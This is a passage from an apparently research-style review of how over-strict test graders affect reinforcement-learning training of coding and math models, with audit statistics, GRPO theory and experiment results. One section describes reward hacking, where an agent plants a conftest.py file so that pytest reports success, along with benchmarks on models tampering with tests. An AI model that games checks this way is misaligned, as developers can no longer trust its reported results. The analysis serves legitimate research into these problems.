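| Issue rewritten, task kept | 330 (9.4%) | 473 (8.9%) | 430 (4.8%) | 1,233 (6.9%) |
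| Kept unchanged | 1,756 (50.0%) | 1,303 (24.5%) | 3,208 (35.5%) | 6,267 (35.1%) |

In most of the other 982 tasks, the reference solution didn't fully fix the issue. Only about a third of the tasks passed the whole audit unchanged, although every task had passed the usual check with the reference solution.

Tests that were too loose outnumbered over-restrictive ones by 1.7 to 1. In the 1,233 tasks with a rewritten issue, the tests had required behaviour that the original issue didn't mention, so an agent could have done everything the issue asked and still failed. Adding the 3,143 over-restrictive cases gives 4,376 tasks, or 24.5%, in which correct work could fail. Off-target tests, which check something other than what the issue asks for, may also fail correct solutions.

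The builders of two of these sets had already tried to keep over-strict tests out. For SWE-rebench V2, several models looked for warning signs, such as a test that requires an approach the issue never mentions, but the set still had the highest share of over-restrictive tests. Liu and colleagues point out that this kind of filter relies on reading the issue, the tests and the reference solution, without scoring any alternative patch. For Scale-SWE, a model writes the issue after seeing the tests. This seems to have helped with missing requirements, since Scale-SWE had the lowest share of rewritten issues, but 18.1% of its tasks still had over-restrictive tests.

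### How far to trust the model judge

As with walinuxagent-951, the rewards came from the training scorer, and Liu and colleagues didn't repeat the runs. The audit also relied on the judge to decide whether an alternative patch was correct. If the judge missed a subtle mistake in a patch, the audit would have counted a sound task as over-restrictive, even though the tests were right to fail that patch.

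Other errors would make the count too low. The judge could find an unjustified check only if it thought of a patch that would fail it, the same limitation that led models to miss faults in their own graders. The judge also gave each task only one verdict, so a test suite that was both too loose and too strict appears in only one row. Liu and colleagues later compared training on the original and repaired tests, but only for suites labelled too loose, so the over-restrictive label has no comparable validation.

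It's also unclear who wrote the tests for half of the tasks, those from Scale-SWE. Liu and colleagues say in one passage that a human-written test decides each task, and in another that an agent writes the tests, under a rule against calling newly introduced functions directly. The SWE-rebench V2 tests come from pull requests, the proposed changes that programmers submit to a project, and Liu and colleagues describe such tests as the work of someone who already had the fix. If an agent wrote the Scale-SWE tests, the 18.1% for that set would be the closest figure in these audits to a rate for model-written graders in actual training data. This is lower than the 23.1% for SWE-rebench V2, but the two sets contain different tasks, so the difference wouldn't show that models write fairer tests than people.

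### Tasks and patches

Several of these estimates are close to 24%, but they don't measure the same thing. The 23.3% to 24.7% for SWE-bench Pro and the 24.5% for the training data are shares of tasks, while Datacurve's 24% is the share of correct patches that were rejected. A task with a narrow test may still pass most correct patches if most solvers choose the same approach as the original programmer, so the share of rejected patches should be lower than the share of faulty tasks. If the two shares really are equal, the faulty tests must reject nearly every correct patch for their tasks. It's at least as likely that Datacurve's judge was too lenient or that OpenAI's filter missed some faulty tasks.

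For training, it also matters whether a test rejects every correct patch or only some of them. Liu and colleagues called a test suite over-restrictive if it rejected even one correct patch, so their count doesn't separate the two kinds.

The faults in SWE-bench Verified also affect measurements of model-written graders, because VerifierBench takes its 47 code tasks from there. Those tasks include no valid patch that the original tests reject, so where the original tests are too narrow, a model-written grader can wrongly reject the same solutions without lowering its score.

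## What theory predicts for a model trained on an over-strict grader

The audits count tasks whose tests can fail correct work. In group-relative training, what a model learns from these tasks also depends on which correct attempts fail and what else can pass. Simple mathematical models of training can predict only the direction and rough size of the effect in each case, because they treat a whole attempt as a single choice and leave out much of a real training run.

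### Fewer informative groups

Suppose a model solves a task correctly with probability *p*, and the grader passes correct attempts at rate *a* and never passes a wrong one. Each attempt then passes with probability *pa*. A group of *G* independent attempts is uninformative if they all fail, which has probability (1 − *pa*)ᴳ, or if they all pass, which has probability (*pa*)ᴳ. The remaining groups are informative:

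> share of informative groups = 1 − (1 − *pa*)ᴳ − (*pa*)ᴳ

For a task that the model solves one time in five, with groups of eight, the formula gives:

| Acceptance rate *a* | Chance that an attempt passes | Informative groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 83% |
| 2/3 | 13% | 68% |
| 1/4 | 5% | 34% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

Larger groups can compensate for a low acceptance rate, unless *a* = 0. With *a* = 1/4, it takes 35 attempts per group instead of eight to get back to 83%.

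An average acceptance rate can therefore be misleading. In a training set of such tasks where *a* averages two thirds, 68% of the groups are informative if every grader accepts two thirds of correct attempts. If a third of the graders reject everything and the others accept all correct attempts, only 55% are informative (two thirds of 83%). GPT-6 Astra's graders in VerifierBench were much closer to the second pattern. For a given average, an uneven distribution always makes fewer groups informative, because the informative share rises fastest when *a* is low. Raising *a* from 0 to 1/4 adds 34 percentage points, while raising it from 3/4 to 1 adds only about 10.

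In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) observed this loss when training on mathematics problems with a rule-based grader that compares final answers. Early in training, the grader found no correct answer in 50% of the groups of eight, while language models that rechecked the same answers found none in 35%. Xu and colleagues also prove that false negatives reduce how far the model's probabilities move in each training step, assuming that training with correct rewards would keep raising the success rate. The size of this movement is a reasonable measure of lost signal, but a large step can also go in an unhelpful direction.

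On easy tasks, an over-strict grader can make more groups informative than a sound one. If a model solves a task 90% of the time, a sound grader makes 57% of the groups informative, and a grader that accepts two thirds of correct solutions (*a* = 2/3) makes 98% of them informative. Three quarters of the attempts the over-strict grader fails are correct, even though it seems to give the model more to learn from. If the model always solves the task (*p* = 1), training with a sound grader would not change it, but training with a grader that accepts only some correct solutions would keep changing it. A developer who selects tasks by their share of informative groups may therefore favour some of the worst graders.

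Gupta and Joshi (2026) explain in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, that some training methods discard uninformative groups. Tasks whose graders reject every solution then drop out of training without anyone deciding to remove them. If these graders are concentrated in one type of task, as they seem to be in the state tasks of VerifierBench, the model gets less practice at that type.

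### Random rejection

The simplest theory of grading errors assumes that a correct attempt's chance of passing doesn't depend on how the agent did the task. Let *f* be the false-positive rate and *n* the false-negative rate, so that *n* = 1 − *a*. A wrong attempt earns *f* on average and a correct one earns 1 − *n*. If *r* is the reward that the attempt deserves, 1 or 0, both cases fit on one line:

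> average reward = *f* + (1 − *f* − *n*) × *r*

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) start from this in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. The constant term *f* raises every attempt's expected reward and the group's average equally, so it doesn't affect what the model learns on average. The factor 1 − *f* − *n* shrinks the expected policy gradient, which determines how training moves the model, but doesn't change its direction. With *a* = 2/3 and *f* = 5%, the gradient has 62% of its full length.

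Statisticians call this factor Youden's index, or *J*. Apart from missing verdicts, the VerifierBench score of Yin and colleagues is *J* multiplied by 100 and averaged over tasks. GPT-6 Astra scores 62.1. Its all-reject graders have *J* = 0, and most of its other graders have a *J* close to 1. If all its graders instead had average error rates, a model trained on them would learn at about 62% of full strength.

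Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what happens over a whole training run. They treat the model as choosing among a few recurring ways of attempting a task, some correct and some wrong. In the simplest version, the share *b* of wrong attempts changes at the rate

> −η × (*J* / σ) × *b*²(1 − *b*)²

where η sets the speed of training and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, by which GRPO divides them. Everything except *J* is positive, so the sign of *J* decides the outcome. Wrong attempts die out if *J* is positive and take over if it is negative, and at *J* = 0 there is no trend. As long as *J* stays positive, errors in grading change how long learning takes but not where it ends. Rad and colleagues estimate that *J* = 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps.

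A grader that never passes wrong work can't have a negative *J*, so in this theory the worst it can do is stop the model from learning. But a grader that shares a mistake with its reference solution, like the one that counts invoices due on 1 March as overdue, has a negative *J*, so training teaches the model that mistake.

The estimate of twice as many steps is also too optimistic for the final stage of training. According to the same equations, the share of wrong attempts eventually falls in proportion to 1/*t*² (where *t* is training time) if there are no false negatives, but only in proportion to 1/*t* if there are any. Reducing the remaining mistakes to a hundredth therefore takes about a hundred times as long with false negatives, compared with ten times as long without them. When a model is nearly always right and the grader is accurate, a rare mistake is often the only failure in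 its group, so it gets a large penalty. If the grader also fails correct attempts, the mistake is more likely to share its group with other failures, which makes its penalty smaller.

Cai and colleagues propose two corrections:

- The backward correction replaces each reward with (reward − *f*) / (1 − *f* − *n*). If *f* = 0 and *a* = 1/4, a pass counts as 4 and a failure as 0, so a correct attempt is worth 1 on average, as it should be. The method needs both error rates, and it amplifies chance fluctuations when the denominator is small.
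- The forward correction gives each pass the weight *n* and each failure the weight *n* − 1, which are +0.75 and −0.25 in the same example. Correct attempts then average zero and wrong ones average −0.25, so training works by making wrong attempts less likely. It needs only the false-negative rate, which Cai and colleagues estimate by having a small language model recheck a sample of the failed attempts.

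Both corrections assume that the error rates are known and depend only on whether the attempt is correct. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) relaxes this somewhat by letting the error rates differ between tasks, which suits training sets where each task has its own grader. GRPO's usual scaling would cancel either correction, because subtracting the group's average removes any constant added to the rewards, and dividing by the standard deviation removes any constant they are multiplied by. Cai and colleagues therefore skip this scaling.

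The corrections are limited even when the assumptions hold. If errors are random, the expected gradient already points in the right direction, so a correction can change the size and variability of the steps but not their average direction. The forward weight, for example, is the original reward minus a constant. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that such a constant does not change the expected gradient in the idealised setting, and they attribute its effect to features of real training, such as the small number of attempts per group and GRPO's limits on each update.

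### Pressure toward the grader author's style

Graders rarely reject correct work at random. A program usually returns the same verdict on the same submission, and the correct submissions it rejects tend to have something in common. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote nearly 5,000 answers to mathematics problems without changing their meaning, for instance by adding a full stop, and ran them through four common graders. For one grader, whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the wrong rejections. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* calls such errors systematic. A model can learn to avoid systematic errors, in this case by leaving out the full stop, but not random ones.

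A small example shows how this changes training. Suppose 10% of a model's attempts are correct and in the style that the grader accepts, 50% are correct in other styles, and 40% are wrong. In a softmax policy, each kind of attempt has a number called a logit, and raising the logit makes that kind more likely. The expected change in a logit is proportional to

> share of attempts × (reward − average reward)

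Under the over-strict grader, only the first kind earns a reward, so the average reward is 0.1. The logit for the accepted style changes by 0.1 × (1 − 0.1) = +0.09, the one for the other correct styles by 0.5 × (0 − 0.1) = −0.05, and the one for wrong attempts by 0.4 × (0 − 0.1) = −0.04. Under a sound grader, the average reward is 0.6 and the changes are quite different. The table also includes a grader that passes the same share of correct attempts, one in six, but picks them at random:

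| Kind of attempt | Share | Sound grader | Random rejection | Rejection by style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, accepted style | 0.1 | +0.04 | +0.007 | +0.09 |
| Correct, other styles | 0.5 | +0.20 | +0.033 | −0.05 |
| Wrong | 0.4 | −0.24 | −0.04 | −0.04 |

Random rejection divides all the changes by six, as the theory of random errors predicts. Rejection by style has the same effect on wrong attempts, but it also adds 0.083 to the accepted style and subtracts 0.083 from the others. The model therefore gets the same weak signal about correctness and a stronger one about style. The two over-strict graders have the same acceptance rate and the same *J*, so neither figure shows the difference.

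In Cai and colleagues' general formula, this extra term is the covariance between the grader's errors and the features that make an attempt more or less likely under the current policy. Their corrections can't remove it because they use only the verdict, and a correct attempt in an unaccepted style gets the same 0 as a wrong attempt. Cai and colleagues found that the corrections still helped when the false-negative rate depended on the answer's format, but that rate was at most 45%, so correct answers in every format passed more often than not. The grader for Django-11734, by contrast, failed every patch that edited an `__init__.py` file.

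Accuracy can still end up high. In the example, only correct attempts pass, so with enough training the accepted style takes over and every attempt is correct. The other correct styles, which were five times as common at the start, disappear. The grader's acceptance rate for correct attempts rises from one in six to 100% because the model stops producing the work the grader rejects, so someone who measured the grader on the trained model's attempts would conclude that it is fair.

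A sound grader can also narrow the range of methods a model uses. Rad and colleagues show that, even without grading errors, the correct method that was most common at the start tends to displace the others. But this pressure fades as wrong attempts disappear, because eventually there are no failures left to compare with. Under an over-strict grader, the pressure continues until only the accepted style is left, which may have been rare before training.

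How much this matters depends on the style. A model loses nothing by learning to leave out full stops, but one that learns to repair database bugs in `query.py` will do worse when the bug is somewhere else. Different graders' requirements may also cancel out, for example if one requires two decimals and another requires none. This is less likely when a single model writes thousands of graders, because it will probably repeat the same requirements in many of them.

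Style-dependent rejection can even lower accuracy for a while. If 10% of attempts are correct in the accepted style, 70% are correct in other styles and 20% are wrong, their logits change by +0.09, −0.07 and −0.02. The logit for wrong attempts falls much less than the logit for correct attempts in other styles, so wrong attempts gain part of the share those styles lose. Accuracy initially drops below 80%, even though the grader has never passed a wrong attempt and *J* is positive. This result depends on giving each kind of attempt its own logit. In a language model, the same parameters produce all kinds of attempts, so it's uncertain how often such a drop would occur. According to Gupta and Joshi, no analysis like the one for random errors exists yet for errors that depend on the response and that a model can learn to exploit.

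All this assumes that the model sometimes produces the accepted style. If it does so once in 10,000 attempts, a group of eight has a 0.08% chance of containing a pass, and the first pass takes 1,250 groups on average. A training run that visits the task ten times will almost certainly never produce one. In Rad and colleagues' model, a method whose probability is exactly zero can never appear. The grader for pylint-4551 requires the helper name `get_annotation`, which a model that doesn't remember the original fix probably produces so rarely that the task is unsolvable in practice, even though a passing solution exists. Training on other tasks might make the accepted style common enough to appear, if those tasks reward the same habits.

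### Do false negatives only slow learning?

A common summary of the theory is that false negatives slow learning down and false positives send it in the wrong direction. There is a good argument for the first claim, since a model that maximises its reward will be correct if only correct attempts pass. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, even a grader that rejected every English answer only delayed learning. But the argument assumes that the model can reach a style the grader accepts, that it trains for long enough, and that nothing holds it back.

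Many training methods do hold the model back. They subtract a penalty (the KL penalty) for moving away from the original model, which keeps it from forgetting other skills. Training then ends in a compromise, in which each kind of attempt keeps its original share multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its average reward. (The shares are then rescaled to add up to 100%.) Suppose this factor is 6 for attempts that always pass and 1 for attempts that never do. Starting again from shares of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, the final accuracy is:

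- 90% under the sound grader, since the ratio of correct to wrong attempts is 0.6 × 6 to 0.4;
- 73% if the grader rejects by style, since the ratio is (0.1 × 6 + 0.5) to 0.4;
- 67% if it rejects at random, since each correct attempt passes one time in six and the factor for all of them is the sixth root of 6, about 1.35.

These figures are for plain rewards, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation would change them somewhat. Each figure is the point where training settles, so more training wouldn't close the gap. Gupta and Joshi use the same reasoning to reconcile Rad and colleagues' result with studies that found lower final accuracy. *Noise-corrected GRPO* also concludes that errors in the reward lead training to a worse end point. Even without a penalty, a delay lowers final accuracy if the computing budget runs out before the model catches up, which it never does if the grader rejects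 every solution.

The second half of the summary is also too sweeping. Random false positives just reduce *J*, as random false negatives do. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) finds that training with weak test suites that let some wrong programs through didn't make those programs more common. It attributes this to the suites' positive *J*, meaning that they still separated right from wrong on average.

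False positives are dangerous when the model can produce them reliably. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* proposes a measure called the conditional advantage, which is how much better or worse than average the attempts with the triggering feature would score under a perfect grader. If the feature is common and those attempts are worse than average, rewarding it makes the model worse. If they are better than average, the model picks up the feature and then stops improving, because nearly every attempt passes.

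Which kind of error costs more also depends on how good the model already is. Take two graders with *J* = 0.3, one that fails 70% of correct attempts and one that passes 70% of wrong ones. In Rad and colleagues' equation, learning speed is proportional to *J*/σ:

| Attempts that are correct | *J*/σ with false negatives only | *J*/σ with false positives only |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.26 | 0.70 |
| 95% | 0.66 | 2.47 |

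The model learns 1.8 times as fast from the over-strict grader on a task it rarely solves, and almost four times as fast from the lenient grader on a task it has nearly mastered. This is because GRPO amplifies the rarer verdict, which is the reliable one in both of these cases. The usual advice to prefer strict graders therefore makes the most sense for difficult tasks. Gupta and Joshi report that false positives did more harm than false negatives at equal *J* in Rad and colleagues' own programming experiments, where the model solved only about a fifth of the problems even after training without grading errors. All of this applies to random errors, so it doesn't cover false positives that the model can trigger deliberately.

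### When an exploit is the only way to pass

The strongest argument that false negatives are harmful comes from tasks on which honest work never passes. Suppose a grader that uses pytest rejects every honest solution, and an agent occasionally leaves behind a `conftest.py` file that makes pytest report success. If one attempt in a group of eight does this, it passes and the seven honest ones fail. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation, so the exploit gets an advantage of +2.65 and each honest attempt gets −0.38, including those that solved the task.

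If the grader accepted correct work and four honest attempts had also passed, the exploit and the four honest successes would each get an advantage of +0.77. If every attempt had passed, the exploit's advantage would be zero. On a solvable task, the exploit's advantage therefore shrinks as honest solutions become more common. When a task is unsolvable, a group provides a training signal only if it contains an exploit, so everything the model learns from the task favours exploits over honest work.

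Even rare exploits can affect training. If an agent tries an exploit once in every 1,000 attempts, one pass over 1,000 unsolvable tasks with eight attempts each would produce about eight rewarded exploits. What the model learns from them can carry over to solvable tasks, because the same parameters handle both. Rewards for honest solutions to solvable tasks counteract this, so the risk should increase with the share of tasks that have no honest way to pass. Gupta and Joshi describe a related pattern in training where the model could change its grader. Early attempts to cheat failed and stopped for a while, but later ones succeeded, most readily when honest rewards were scarce.

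The argument applies only if the grader both fails correct work and can be fooled. Many over-strict graders are hard to fool. GPT-5.6 Sol's state graders, for example, blocked every attack in VerifierBench. If neither honest work nor cheating passes, the task wastes computing time but teaches the model nothing bad. However, the attacks in a fixed test set may be easier to block than those a model finds during training. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of graders for agent tasks, so for agents this remains a prediction.

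An over-strict grader can also encourage behaviour that is not quite cheating. An agent that can't tell which file name the invoice grader expects could save the same table under twenty plausible names. One might well match, and the user would get the right table along with nineteen unnecessary copies. In the experiment with the grader that rejected English, a model called OLMo similarly kept giving correct answers but added repetitive English words, which confused the program that detected the language.

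Researchers also deliberately create tasks without an honest solution to measure how readily models cheat. ImpossibleBench consists of programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by tampering or by writing special code for the tested cases. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) uses these tasks to compare models before and after training that rewards cheating. Evaluating a model this way can reveal its tendency to cheat without strengthening it. An all-reject grader accidentally included in a training set creates much the same situation, except that the model is rewarded for passing.

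## What training experiments found

The cleanest test of these predictions would be to train two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with over-strict graders and one with repaired versions of those graders. Some experiments on mathematics come close to this, but experiments on agent tasks change several things at once or repair a different fault.

### Rechecking rejected mathematics answers

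Xu and colleagues first measured how often a widely used rule-based grader, Prime Verifier, rejects correct answers. A DeepSeek model answered more than 250,000 problems four times each. Prime Verifier marked 226,000 properly formatted answers as wrong, but two other language models both graded 87,000 of these (38.5%) as correct. The researchers checked 200 of the 87,000 by hand and found one mistake.

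The 38.5% is a share of the rejected responses, although the paper's abstract presents it as a share of all the model's responses. The grader wrongly rejected about 9% of roughly a million answers, so its acceptance rate was at most about 90%, far better than the 52% that model-written graders averaged in VerifierBench. Most of the wrong rejections came from words in the answer or from differences in formatting or notation, such as an interval where the reference had an inequality.

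To see what these errors cost, Xu and colleagues trained a small model, TinyV, to recognise correct answers that Prime Verifier rejects. TinyV looks only at rejected answers and can overturn the verdict. They then trained two Qwen models with GRPO on 5,000 difficult problems, once with Prime Verifier alone and once with TinyV as well. The table gives the percentage of test questions each model answered correctly:

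| Test set | Qwen2.5-7B: without → with TinyV | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: without → with TinyV |
|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.6 → 68.7 | 62.7 → 69.1 |
| MATH | 72.4 → 73.4 | 79.8 → 80.8 |
| AMC | 44.6 → 43.4 | 48.2 → 53.0 |
| Olympiad | 31.7 → 32.4 | 38.0 → 37.0 |
| **Average** | 51.8 → 54.5 | 57.2 → 60.0 |

The models also learned faster with TinyV, scoring higher at almost every training step. Running it added only 6% to the cost of training.

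Most of the gain in accuracy comes from HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 questions that Xu and colleagues compiled because their answers are hard to grade. Without it, the average gain shrinks from 2.6 points to 0.2 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 2.8 to 1.6 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Even the 1.6-point gain depends on very few questions. It includes a 4.8-point improvement on AMC, which is four questions if the test has 83, as the percentages suggest.

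The test sets also had different graders. Prime Verifier graded the three standard sets, and a model trained with Prime Verifier alone was rewarded for using the formats that verifier accepts, so these sets may understate the benefit of TinyV. A language model graded HardVerify-Math. That set may overstate the benefit, because TinyV was trained on language models' verdicts and could have taught the policy to write answers that such models accept too easily. Gupta and Joshi point out that TinyV's own false-positive rate is unknown.

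Xu and colleagues also chose training problems on which Prime Verifier was known to make this mistake. An ordinary training set would contain fewer such problems, so the gain would presumably be smaller.

A third training run used 5,000 problems from another collection, DeepScaleR, whose answers are easy to check. On HardVerify-Math, the resulting models scored 5.6 and 6.8 points lower than those trained on the hard-to-grade problems with Prime Verifier alone. So it may be better to keep tasks with an unreliable grader than to replace them with easy-to-grade ones, at least if the grader still accepts most correct work. But the two collections differ in more than how easy their answers are to check.

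### A second trial of TinyV

Cai and colleagues also used TinyV to hear appeals against a rule-based grader's rejections, but their results were less encouraging. They trained four models on the DeepScaleR problems and tested them on six sets of mathematics questions, with 16 answers per question and five random seeds. The table shows average accuracy in percent:

| Model | Before training | Rules only | Language model as only grader | Rules and appeals | Appeals and correction |
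|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

Training with appeals alone left three of the four models less accurate than training with the rules did, and the fourth only 0.4 points more accurate. Replacing the rules with a language model gave even worse results, and left Llama less accurate than before training.

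The choice of problems is a likely reason. If the answers in DeepScaleR are as easy to check as Xu and colleagues say, a rule-based grader wrongly rejects few of them. Appeals can then recover few correct answers, while every wrong answer that TinyV accepts adds a false positive. The trial may also have reviewed too few rejections. Gupta and Joshi report that Cai and colleagues sent only about 10% of rejections to the small model to estimate the error rate. If the run with appeals alone used the same sample, it left roughly 90% of wrong rejections uncorrected, so its results are little evidence of what correcting them would do.

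The last column adds the forward correction, which weights passes and failures according to the estimated false-negative rate. It beat the rules on all four models, by 1.4 to 2.4 points. This gain may not come only from accounting for false negatives, because the correction also skips GRPO's comparison with the group's average. With an estimated false-negative rate of 20%, every failure counts as −0.8, even if all the attempts in the group failed, so the model keeps learning from groups that GRPO would ignore.

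Cai and colleagues also tested the forward correction on artificially corrupted rewards, with 20% false negatives and 10% false positives. It worked about equally well whether they set its assumed false-negative rate to 10%, 20% or 30%. If the exact rate hardly matters, some of the benefit may come from the changed method rather than from repairing grading errors.

The gain also depends on the measure. The table shows how often a single answer is right. When given eight tries at each question, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Llama did slightly better with the rules alone (42.6% and 27.7%) than with appeals and the correction (42.4% and 26.8%).

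Cai and colleagues also tested errors that depend on the format of the answer, which is closer to how over-strict graders behave. The artificial grader rejected 5% of correct answers in some formats and 45% in others, and accepted 20% of wrong answers. Without a correction, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score fell from 20.3% before training to 17.6% after it. With the forward correction, it rose to 31.9%. Under the theory of random errors, the uncorrected model should have improved slowly, because even in the worse formats the grader accepted correct answers far more often than wrong ones (*J* = 0.35). The theory therefore doesn't account for the drop, but the false positives may have caused it, rather than the rejection of correct answers.

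### Later experiments on mathematics and code

Gupta and Joshi's survey describes several other experiments that bear on the cost of false negatives:

- Huang and colleagues combined a rule-based grader with a model that took over when the rules didn't find a match, much like TinyV. Accuracy rose by 2.3 points and training took 25.7% longer.
- *xVerify*, a trained grader that is far more accurate than the rule-based library Math-Verify, improved the trained model by only 0.8 points.
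- Rad and colleagues added random errors to the tests for programming problems. Training with accurate tests produced a score of 20.8. At *J* = 0.3, it produced 16.0 when most of the errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives.
- In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, random false negatives mostly just delayed learning, but an OLMo model whose grader rejected half of its correct answers also ended at a lower accuracy.

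The gain of 2.3 points is close to what Xu and colleagues found, so it seems plausible that repairing a rule-based mathematics grader adds two or three points. The gain from *xVerify* shows that a grader can become much more accurate without much improving the model trained with it. The larger loss in Rad and colleagues' experiment came from a much higher error rate than rule-based mathematics graders usually have.

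This evidence relies heavily on Qwen models. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a model, 44 use one. In one experiment, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its accuracy on 500 questions from the MATH set by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. The gains from random rewards didn't carry over to Llama and OLMo models. One proposed explanation is that Qwen had seen the questions before, since it could reconstruct more than half of them from the first 60% of the text. If a model improves this much without a meaningful grader, a difference of one or two points between graders is hard to interpret. This problem affects the results of both Xu and colleagues and Cai and colleagues, who used Qwen2.5-Math models and MATH questions.

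All the experiments with naturally occurring false negatives concern answer matching. A mathematics answer is a short piece of text, and a model can often get it past an over-strict grader by changing the notation. In an agent task, the grader may reject a correct solution because of which file the agent edited or which tool it called, and the agent can do little about that without knowing what the grader checks.

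### Curated and rejected programming tasks

Liu and colleagues have since run the kind of training study on agent tasks that Gupta and Joshi's survey lacked. They trained two copies of Qwen3.5-4B to fix bugs in Python projects, one on the 7,500 tasks that had passed their audit and the other on 7,500 tasks that had failed it. All 15,000 tasks had passed the usual check with the reference solution. They used a group-relative training method with the same settings for both copies.

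When all eight attempts at a task passed, the software counted it as mastered and stopped using it. By step 250, the first copy had mastered 35.3% of its tasks (about 2,650) and the second 23.8% (about 1,785). Liu and colleagues also tested both copies on 483 problems from SWE-bench Verified, with four attempts at each. The copy trained on curated tasks scored higher at all five points where they compared the two.

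This is good evidence that the audit selects better training tasks, but weak evidence about the effect of strict tests. About 52% of the tasks the audit rejected had tests that were too loose, and 30% had tests that were too strict. In most of the rest, the tests checked the wrong thing or the reference solution didn't fix the bug. Loose tests alone could explain the lower scores on SWE-bench Verified, because they reward patches that don't work.

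Loose tests can't explain the difference in mastery, though, because they are easier to pass and should make more tasks look mastered. Something else in the rejected set must have more than offset this effect. Over-restrictive tests are an obvious candidate, since a task whose tests fail some correct patches is unlikely to produce eight passes out of eight. Liu and colleagues also suspect that the model kept attempting tasks it could probably never master, possibly because of incomplete instructions or misdirected tests. But the rejected tasks may have been harder. Complicated bugs are more likely to have an unclear description or a test that misses something, and the experiment didn't separate these faults from difficulty.

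The two sets may also differ in where their tasks came from. Liu and colleagues describe them as matched in size and mixture, but they report that 2,086 tasks from R2E-Gym passed the audit and only 1,429 failed, so the sources can't match exactly unless some tasks appear twice. They also report that most of their comparisons rest on a single training run each.

A longer run suggests that faulty tasks don't do overwhelming damage. Liu and colleagues trained the same model on 3,606 R2E-Gym tasks without repairing any of them, and its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 47.4% to 62.0%. A model trained on the curated tasks reached 65.0%, and both models scored 38.3% on the first version of SWE-bench Pro. These runs weren't a controlled comparison, and R2E-Gym had the smallest share of over-restrictive tests of the three sources. The run on unrepaired tasks also dropped any task that the model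 repeatedly failed, which would remove tasks whose graders reject every solution as well as tasks that were too hard.

### Stricter tests on the same tasks

Liu and colleagues' other comparison is much better controlled, and it favours stricter graders. They had a model strengthen tests that were too loose, so that the tests would reject wrong patches they had previously passed. The reference solution still had to pass, and every new check had to follow from the issue or from the project's established behaviour. This worked for 4,909 of 5,351 tasks. They then trained two copies of Qwen3.5-4B on the same 4,889 tasks, one with the original tests and one with the strengthened tests.

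The copy trained with the strengthened tests scored higher on SWE-bench Verified at every comparison point. It had reached 59.1% by step 200, while the copy trained with the original tests scored at most 55.5% up to step 350. But the copy with the strengthened tests appeared to learn its training tasks more slowly. By step 250 it had mastered 29.0% of them, compared with 40.9% for the other copy.

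Liu and colleagues treat this gap as an estimate of how much of the apparent mastery was false. Some of it surely was, but the strengthened tests may also reject correct patches, as the check for `[('read', '/')]` might. If they do, those rejections also lowered measured mastery, and the estimate is too high.

Adding checks helped overall, even though a model wrote them and some may have been unjustified. For anyone deciding how strict to make a test, that matters more than the exact size of the gap. The unjustified checks may still have done some harm, since nobody trained a third copy of the model without them for comparison. The experiment also started with tests that were known to accept wrong patches. Adding checks to tests that already reject wrong work would bring the same risks without the benefit.

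The two comparisons also show that how well models master the training tasks is a poor guide to the quality of a grader, because models mastered the better set of tasks more fully in one comparison and less fully in the other.

### Websites with impossible tasks

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, studied tasks that nobody could complete. A language model generated 500 websites, such as shops, banks and government portals, together with 6,842 tasks and the conditions for completing them. Only 48.6% of the tasks had a sequence of actions that led to success. The others were impossible because links were broken, buttons were missing, data was contradictory, or the site could never reach the state that counted as success. Human testers completed 36.9% of the tasks.

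Zhang and colleagues' pipeline looks for these faults and repairs them before training. Afterwards, 94.8% of the tasks were possible and the testers completed 91.4%. A simpler method that only applied fixed rules, for example to find broken links, raised the share of possible tasks to 53.2%, but the testers' success rate fell to 27.2%.

They then trained very small agents, with fewer than 10 million parameters, on several versions of the websites. They used PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), which compares an attempt with a learned estimate of the expected reward rather than with other attempts in a group. Agents trained on the unrepaired sites learned poorly, and giving them partial rewards for progress helped only a little. Repairing the sites helped even without partial rewards, and combining repairs with partial rewards worked best.

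To see which parts of the pipeline mattered, Zhang and colleagues removed them one at a time:

| Part removed | Tasks that could be completed | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | 58.7% |
| Check for contradictions between pages | 84.3% | 48.8% |
| Checks of the content | 80.4% | 44.9% |
| Check that tasks are possible | 75.6% | 38.5% |
| Validation of database changes | 93.9% | 48.1% |
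| Partial rewards | 94.8% | 42.6% |

In the first four rows, success falls by about one point for each additional percentage point of impossible tasks. This would be a large effect, but it may not all come from learning. If the test websites lacked the same repairs as the training websites, some test tasks were impossible too. Even on that assumption, removing the check for impossible tasks lowered the agent's success on possible ones from about 62% to 51%. The averages come from three training runs per version.

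An impossible task resembles a task with a grader that rejects everything, since no honest attempt can succeed at either. But a missing button on a broken website can also mislead an agent about how websites work, which a faulty grader at the end of an attempt wouldn't do. The agents also earned partial rewards, so they could still learn something from impossible tasks, unlike a model trained with pass/fail rewards.

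This experiment and the one with strengthened tests both involve grading conditions written by language models, but neither isolates the effect of the unjustified conditions. None of these studies compared a model trained on over-strict graders written by a language model with one trained on repaired versions of the same graders. The closest substitutes are the mathematics experiments, in which hand-written rules reject correct answers because of their notation.

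### Whether the accepted style takes over

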